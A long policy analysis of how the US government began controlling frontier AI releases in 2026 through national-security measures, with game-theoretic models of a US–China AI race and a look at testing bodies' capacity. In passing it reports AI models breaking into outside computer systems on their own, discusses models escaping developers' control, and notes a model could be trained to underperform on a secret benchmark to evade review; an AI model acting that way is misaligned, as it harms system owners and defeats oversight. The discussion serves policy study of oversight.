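Until 2026, the American government controlled where AI chips could go but let companies decide when to release a model. That changed within a few months. After Anthropic announced a model that could break into widely used software, the Trump administration set up a review of new frontier models, forced two of them off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. It cited national security and acted without a new law from Congress. So far the result has been mostly discretion, with officials deciding case by case under a framework they have not published.

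### What securitisation means

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that people in authority turn an issue into a security issue by the way they talk about it, a process they called securitisation. A leader declares that something valuable, such as the state or the economy, faces an existential threat. The leader then claims the right to take measures outside normal politics, such as acting in secret or setting aside the usual rules. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience, such as legislators or voters, accepts the claim.

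They were wary of treating problems as security matters and generally preferred governments to handle them through ordinary debate and legislation. An emergency gives officials more power and fewer obligations to explain how they use it.

People who worry about AI have tried to securitise it themselves. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments responded with summits and voluntary commitments, but none used emergency powers to stop a model. A much narrower threat, to computer systems, had more effect three years later.

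The sociologist Didier Bigo and others object that the theory overemphasizes speeches. They argue that security officials often turn issues into security matters through routines such as watch lists and databases, which the public rarely hears about. The events of 2026 fit both accounts, since the administration issued a public order and then carried out much of it by e-mail.

### The institutes drop "safety"

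Governments had already begun to describe AI testing as a security matter. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious crimes and attacks that AI could assist, such as biological weapons, hacking and fraud, and would not work on bias or free speech.

In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he wanted CAISI to look for risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* describes CAISI's main goal as unchanged.

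The institutes' new names are a poor guide to their work. The British institute still studies whether models might deceive their developers or escape their control, so a body devoted to security can take loss of control seriously. But it has no legal power to stop a model.

### Mythos and the change of course

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in software before attackers had anything similar. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. It cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason suggests that officials wanted to use the model as well as restrict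 it.

Policy then moved quickly. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the Commerce Department's new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

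Trump cancelled the 21 May signing of an executive order over concerns that it might weaken America's lead in AI. Accounts of the draft conflict. The Next Web describes a mandatory 90-day review and formal power for the government to evaluate models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the draft "nearly identical" to the order Trump eventually signed. If The Next Web is right, the fear of losing the AI race turned a mandatory review into a voluntary one within two weeks.

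### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Most of it concerns defence against hackers. Agencies must protect their own systems, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse where companies and officials work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

One section deals with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, must work with other agencies on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

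Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the companies. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before an early release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after that release. It also states that its section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

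A head start makes sense against hackers. Suppose a model can find hundreds of flaws in hospital software. If the software's makers get the model a month before criminals do, they can repair many of the flaws first. A month would do much less against a model that could help someone design a virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. It would do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control before the review began.

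### How a voluntary review became de facto licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the version for the general public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic probably could not have checked every user's nationality, so the only sure way to comply was to block everyone.

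OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. By 8 July, the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

| Model | What the government did | Legal authority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Objected to 70 more users | None stated | Unclear |
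| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Export-control law | The public lost access |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | None; it was a request | Clearance within 12 days |

Conner, the vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls this de facto licensing because developers in effect need the government's consent to release a model, although no statute requires it. His paper for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but the steps together do. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and signals when the company may release it to everyone. Conner sees the treatment of Anthropic as a warning to any developer that might refuse.

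Some conservatives agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes the order as creating a de facto preapproval regime for frontier models that was not really voluntary.

A rough calculation shows why a company would comply with a request it could legally refuse. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and any revenue lost to a delay would go to rivals. Waiting 30 days would cost the company $600 million. If it refused and the government blocked the model for 90 days, it would lose $1.8 billion. It would therefore do better to wait if it thought the chance of such a block was more than one in three, which was easy to believe after 12 June.

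The White House disputes this description. When Trump signed the order, officials said in a statement quoted by PBS that they were "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was choosing who received new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these decisions themselves. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases. That may be true if officials approve only the early customers, but it is hard to reconcile with the clearance of GPT-5.6. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for what happened to the most capable models that summer, although only a handful of cases support it.

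### Whether the law allows it

Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the president could not have created a mandatory permit system without statutory authority, and predicts that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The prediction is probably right for an explicit licensing rule. But nobody can easily sue over a request that a company has chosen to accept, and the one compulsory measure relied on an existing statute.

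Export-control law fit that measure poorly. The law treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why officials directed the ban at foreigners. But Fable's users can't download it, so under the Commerce Department's long-standing policy their access was not an export.

Even a weak legal argument from the government can be hard for a company to defeat. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control law from most of the ordinary rules that let companies challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a lawsuit takes months, and a frontier model may be out of date before the case ends. Anthropic had publicly released a later version of Fable by November.

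### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the early-August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

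Fortune (2026) describes reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Smaller developers and those that publish their models worry that customers will prefer a few "government-approved" closed models. They can't tell how serious this danger is without seeing the framework's terms.

On 9 September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not published it by the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

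The legal group Protect Democracy had meanwhile sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the government has not disclosed which companies take part or what legal authority it relies on. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none.

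Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's list of the withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government cited an unpublished draft executive order as the legal authority. The other 28 records are messages, nearly all e-mails, notifying AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials had drawn the names from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office.

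These messages are the best evidence that the government chooses who gets a model first. They date from 25 June, the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, so the practice continued after that model's public launch.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking benchmark could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them to escape review. But these risks don't justify hiding the review procedure, and the executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. The NSA could publish its procedure while keeping individual reviews confidential, as the Commerce Department does with chip exports.

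Tests that used to be more open have also become more secret. Value the Markets reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models. CAISI had been sharing information about models' abilities with the public, according to Gizmodo. Without that information, legislators and outside researchers have to rely more on what developers choose to disclose.

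### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, the public was worried about more than hackers using AI. Models had themselves broken into outside computer systems in several incidents, and OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings months earlier. On 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

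The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" without committing anyone to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

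Five days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, leads it. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its joint head and lists the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as members. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

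On 3 December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the Accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, adds that a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due by the same date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also reports January dates for reviews by company boards.

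The Accord improves on the promises that companies made to Biden in 2023, which named no auditors. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. American accounting had this problem until Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditing has no such board. Ferguson's role may add some pressure, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, perhaps including one that advertises an audit it never had. The FTC would find it harder to punish a company that openly withdrew from the Accord.

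### Did security change the government's mind?

The timing suggests that security concerns led to the June order. An article on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted most limits on AI, and says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted it.

But officials had described AI as a security problem before without persuading Trump, who revoked Biden's reporting requirement even though it rested on a defence law. By 2026, an American company had built a model that could do the damage, and the government's computers were among the possible targets. This demonstration probably changed more minds than describing AI as a security problem did.

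The security framing matters more for explaining how the government responded. No federal agency had the power to keep Mythos off the market as an unsafe product, but treating it as a security threat let officials use the NSA, classified tests and export controls at once. It also let an administration that still opposed "overly burdensome regulation" restrict a model without admitting that it had begun to regulate.

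Hostility to Anthropic may be part of the explanation. The company had been in an open dispute with the Defense Department since February. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer says the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Hostility can't explain the request to OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, but it might explain why Anthropic received an order instead of a request. The difference might also be because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and consulted the government before its launch. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

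### How narrow the control is

The main criticism of security-led control is that it is secret, easy to revoke, and strong on hacking and weapons but weak on loss of control over AI. It is plainly secret, and it is easy to revoke because it rests largely on an executive order, whose final section denies anyone a right to enforce it in court. Officials can already treat the next model differently from the last one, and outsiders who don't know the standard could not detect the difference.

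The government's power to hold back models is in some ways narrower than its critics suggest. Under the June order, officials can designate a model as "covered" only because of its hacking ability. They would have no basis for designating a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon but only average at hacking. This may not matter much at present, because the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at both, but it would matter for a specialised biology model.

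If the framework does cover only closed models, it also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a danger, as happened in the Fable case, but can't recall copies of an open one. Reviewing open models before release would therefore be more useful than reviewing closed ones, at least when the open models' abilities are close to the frontier.

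Loss of control is the largest gap. A hacking test provides some evidence about it, since a model would need to be good at breaking into systems to escape from its developer's computers. But a test of what a model can do when asked doesn't show whether it would break into systems unprompted. The review also comes too late to cover a developer's internal use of the model. The AI Now Institute concludes from leaked details that the framework overlooks many of the main concerns about AI safety.

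The administration's responses in June and September fit this criticism. Officials forced a model off the market because they feared hackers would misuse it, but when models themselves broke into other people's systems, the government asked the companies to police themselves. The Accord covers more of what companies do than the June order, because auditors and internal safety teams could in principle examine how a developer uses its models before release, but the government can't compel companies to do any of it.

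It is hard to judge how much safer all this has made anyone, because the government has published no figures on the flaws that companies found and fixed during the early access periods. The access probably led companies to fix some flaws sooner, and so made some attacks harder.

### Pressure to loosen limits

Security agencies have also pushed in the other direction. In its dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department went beyond ending the business relationship and moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label is meant mainly for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. The department has defended the designation in federal court. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic.

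The department's position has some merit. Elected governments and the law should arguably decide how an army fights, and a company that can switch off a weapon's software during a war is a real military problem. But the law places few limits on AI-assisted surveillance, and no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The department's demand to use the model for "all lawful purposes" therefore included many uses that Anthropic considered dangerous. Other developers can also see from the penalty that they may lose far more than one contract if they keep a safety limit.

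A few months later, Commerce decided that the same company's models were too dangerous for the public. The two decisions are consistent if the aim is to give the American state full use of the most capable models and keep them from its enemies, though they look contradictory if the aim is to make AI safer. Security agencies exist to serve the first aim, so they are likely to support safety measures that restrict other people's access and resist those that restrict their own.

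### From discretion to law

Treating an issue as a security matter doesn't always leave it to officials' discretion. Export controls on chips, for example, serve national security and rest on a statute.

American surveillance after the September 2001 attacks shows how discretion can turn into law. President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and e-mails without warrants. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of this surveillance under rules approved by a special court. Telephone companies had pressed for the law because customers were suing them for helping the NSA, and Congress gave them immunity. The law increased supervision of the programme but also made much of it permanent.

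Conner wants Congress to deliberately create a power of this kind for AI. He accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and he would let the government block a model temporarily. But the government would have to disclose its decision, companies could challenge that decision in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. He fears that without such limits a president could hold up one company's model to help a rival, or give one political party early access before an election. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also put licensing into law.

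AI companies might come to support such a law for much the same reason that telephone companies did. A developer that already needs the government's consent loses little if Congress writes the requirement into law, and it gains published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

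## Does competition between nations leave room for binding rules?

Even if Congress and the developers agreed on a licensing law, opponents would argue that it would help China win the AI race. That argument is sound if an accident would do little damage compared with the benefit of winning and the rules would slow developers a lot. But if an accident could do far more damage, or the rules would slow developers only a little, a government can gain by regulating its own companies even if its rival does not.

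### A race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two states compete for a lead in AI that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each decides whether to bind its developers with safety rules, which make an accident less likely but slow the developers down. An accident lowers each state's payoff by D, no matter which state caused it, and the winner still gets the 100.

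| What the two states do | A state's chance of winning | Accident risk | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bind | 50% | 10% | 50 − 0.1D |
| It binds alone | 20% | 30% | 20 − 0.3D |
| Only its rival binds | 80% | 30% | 80 − 0.3D |
| Neither binds | 50% | 40% | 50 − 0.4D |

Each state is better off if both bind their developers than if neither does, because its chance of winning is the same and an accident is less likely. But each can gain by leaving its own developers free.

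Suppose a state's rival accepts binding rules. If the state refuses them, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, an expected gain of 30 if winning is worth 100. The accident risk also rises from 10 to 30 percent, an expected loss of 0.2D, where D is the state's loss from an accident. The state therefore gains by refusing if D is below 150.

Now suppose the rival doesn't bind. A state that binds alone again gives up 30, because its chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 percent. It cuts the accident risk only from 40 to 30 percent, which saves 0.1D, so binding alone is worthwhile only if D is above 300.

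If D is below 150, neither state binds, although both would prefer that both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of regulation usually have in mind. If D is between 150 and 300, each state does best by matching its rival, so the outcome is stable whether both bind or neither does. Above 300, each state does best by binding, whatever the other does.

Trust matters most in the middle range. If D is 200, a state should bind if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If D is 250, a 20 percent chance is enough.

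The middle range exists because a second reckless programme adds less risk here than the first. If two programmes were far more dangerous than one, with a 60 percent accident risk when neither state bound its developers, a state would benefit from binding its developers alone whenever D was above 100. Between 100 and 150, each state would then want to do the opposite of its rival, as in a game of chicken, and the more stubborn state would race while the other held back.

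### How industrial policy changes the prize

A government that has paid for chip factories, bought shares in AI companies and promised voters jobs has more to gain from winning. If this raises the prize from 100 to 130, a 30-percentage-point higher chance of winning is worth 39 (0.3 × 130). Refusing binding rules is then the better choice until D reaches 195 (39 ÷ 0.2), and accepting them alone is better only when D exceeds 390 (39 ÷ 0.1).

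Two states that each stood to lose 170 in an accident could have maintained mutual restraint before the change, but not after it. If each stood to lose 200, restraint would still be possible after the change, but each would have to be 95 percent sure that the other would also show restraint, up from 50 percent before.

Industrial policy could also reduce the difference between winning and losing the AI race, because a country with its own chip factories and competent models loses less if another country comes first. Subsidies meant to secure supplies could therefore make binding rules easier to accept, while subsidies meant to achieve dominance make them harder to accept. American policy has both aims, though American officials talk much more about dominance.

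### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, leaves little room for restraint. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

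In Armstrong et al.'s model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces the chance to zero. Enmity has much the same effect as the size of the prize in the game above. But Armstrong et al. assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which excludes the high values of D that make states bind themselves out of self-interest.

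Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, two states either pause work on superintelligence, which removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They find the same three outcomes as in the game above, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. They also find a fourth outcome, impossible between equal states, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

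Roussel and his co-authors argue that a stable pause is becoming more likely because polls and open letters show growing fear of AI. Such polls and letters are weak evidence about governments, whose joint statements became less cautious in 2025. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

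Restraint can also hold without any rules. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by company leaders' calls for a slower pace, models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

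Researchers who model AI competition disagree about whether openness makes it safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close cuts more corners. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Governments watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, which is a reason to favour rules that make developers disclose what they have built.

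*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4 percent.

Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of that gap in risk, even if each company still ignores the risk it imposes on the others. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the two causes are removed in the other order, and its average share is 65 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed,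 which guarantees that the contest plays a large role.

### Subsidies, weak rules and market incentives

Besides changing the prize, governments make computing power cheaper through subsidies and land for data centres, and more expensive for rivals through export controls. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Its key number, θ, is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe as well as capable.

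If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely when θ is below 1 and more likely when it is above 1. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so a government that subsidises data centres can't tell from this model whether it is making AI safer.

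Jensen and his co-authors also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals stay in the race and neglect safety to keep up. This gives some support to the idea that a commanding American lead would allow more time for safety. However, the developer in the model gains nothing from better performance once it is sure of winning, while real companies also want better products to sell. The results come from solving many numerical examples, not from a general proof.

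A poorly targeted rule can make AI less safe even without a foreign rival. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), one company develops a general model and another adapts it for customers. In the simplest example, the two split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the second company raises it further to 0.5. If a regulator requires only the second company to reach 0.49, the developer does nothing, knowing that the other company must do the work. Final safety falls only slightly, to 0.49, but the developer no longer contributes to it, which matters because the worst dangers of frontier AI arise with the developer.

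When the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the second company, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its share. A rule can therefore help the companies it binds, but the profit depends on customers paying more for a safer product. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

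By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum standard never lowers investment in safety in a market where several companies compete to sell products built on one developer's model. Competition pushes these companies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, but the developer may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Strict standards reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. He also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk, so his more hopeful result covers harms such as a chatbot's bad legal advice but doesn't extend to models that could help someone build a weapon.

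### The AI Action Plan and the summits

American policy in 2025 followed the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, presented AI as a race for global dominance. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that one section was titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and that the administration complained in the plan that too many international bodies had "advocated for burdensome regulations". The plan did call for CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks and supported research on controlling AI, but it put no safety duties on developers. It also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

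International statements also moved away from safety. In 2023, the G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct asking developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

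The word's absence is weak evidence that the law changed, since the G7's 2023 code was voluntary. It is better evidence that governments had stopped doing the preparatory work for a binding agreement. Kraus lists several exceptions, including joint testing by national AI institutes and an international scientific report on AI safety.

France's change of position is more revealing, because it began before Trump returned to office. In 2022, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023, the new French developer Mistral raised €105 million, and later that year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of Mistral, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Once France had a company that might capture some of the gains from AI, its government became less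 willing to bind it. Lobbying by Mistral and much larger companies probably contributed, and concern about Europe's competitiveness, the subject of Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the EU, was growing anyway.

### How much safety rules slow developers

O's warning was a prediction, and most of the evidence on compliance costs also consists of predictions. In 2021, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent of its value. The estimate was for products such as hiring software.

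For frontier models, time matters more than money. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 lasted 12 days. If America's lead over China is six months, the low end of the range senators cited, 12 days is about 7 percent of that lead, and a 30-day review would be about 16 percent. The developer can keep training its next model during a review, so the delays don't add up across models.

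When a rule delays a developer's own use of its models, the delays add up. Suppose a company builds a new generation of models every six months with the help of the last one, and a rule makes it wait three months before using each new model for research. Each generation then takes nine months. A rival that started six months behind but still built a generation every six months would catch up after 18 months.

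Requiring developers to devote more computing power to safety would slow them much less, at least under Gan's assumptions. He assumes that companies put half of their computing power into improving their models and 5 percent into safety. If a rule doubled the safety share by taking computing power from research, the 18-month period would grow by only about 0.6 months. The effect is small because Gan assumes that doubling computing power speeds up research by only about 40 percent.

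In the two-state game, a rule like that would not reduce a state's chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent. If it reduced the chance to 40 percent and prevented just as many accidents, the thresholds would fall by two thirds.

| Version of the game | Neither state binds if D is below | Each binds even alone if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 300 |
| Prize raised to 130 | 195 | 390 |
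| Original prize, but binding alone leaves a 40% chance of winning | 50 | 100 |

The burden a rule imposes can thus matter more than the size of the prize. But a less burdensome rule may also prevent fewer accidents. When Gan requires every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety without limiting its speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Under the common rule on research, it is 4 percent. If he is even roughly right, competition with China is a weak argument against testing and safety spending, but a serious argument against a unilateral limit on speed.

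### Distillation and the time to catch up

How much a leading country can slow down without losing its lead also depends on where its rival's progress comes from. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

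If the American official is right, the United States has more room for safety rules than talk of a race suggests. A company that copies the leader's models can get close quickly, but it has less to copy as the gap narrows. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's advances, through all channels, not only distillation. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, which is one argument for keeping chip controls while passing safety rules. Blocking distillation would also make catching up take longer.

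In the same model, a domestic rule that limits monthly risk, or one that delays a company's use of new AI models for research, makes the leading country safer but can raise the risk for the world. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when AI models are most capable, and this gives a follower with weaker safety research the chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

### Talks between the United States and China

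The two governments began to discuss these dangers more formally in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

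In a speech on 10 November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

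Even so, the talks could make binding rules more likely if both governments believe that an accident would do great harm. In the middle range of the game, each state accepts binding rules if it is confident enough that the other will, and officials who have seen how the other side tests its models have more reason to be confident. If the governments expect less harm than that, each would still gain by cheating, so talks won't be enough without an agreement that includes inspections and a credible response to violations.

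Chatham House, a British think tank, considers such an agreement politically untenable at present. It argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods, and that the United States has no reason to accept an international agreement when it could regulate its companies by itself. The point about inspections is strong, but the one about the United States is weaker, because the main thing an agreement could offer Washington is restraint on Chinese developers, which a domestic law would not provide.

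Inspectors might not need to see the weights. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause in which each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Gan calculates how long such a pause could last. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the later a country cheats, the faster it can reach the frontier and the less time its rival has to respond. In his example, both countries have an incentive to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

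## Do governments have the capacity to write and enforce the rules?

Officials who licensed models at home, or audited data centres under an agreement with China, would have to judge whether developers were telling the truth about their systems. This work requires expert staff, access to the models, computing power, legal authority to act on bad results, and enough independence to report results the government doesn't want to hear. The American and British testing bodies have skilled people and usually get access, but neither can demand a model or stop its release. Industrial policy has brought money and experts into government without giving the testers those powers. In the United States, the Supreme Court has also made independence harder to protect by law.

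### Two testing bodies and what they can't compel

CAISI, officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, because a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years.

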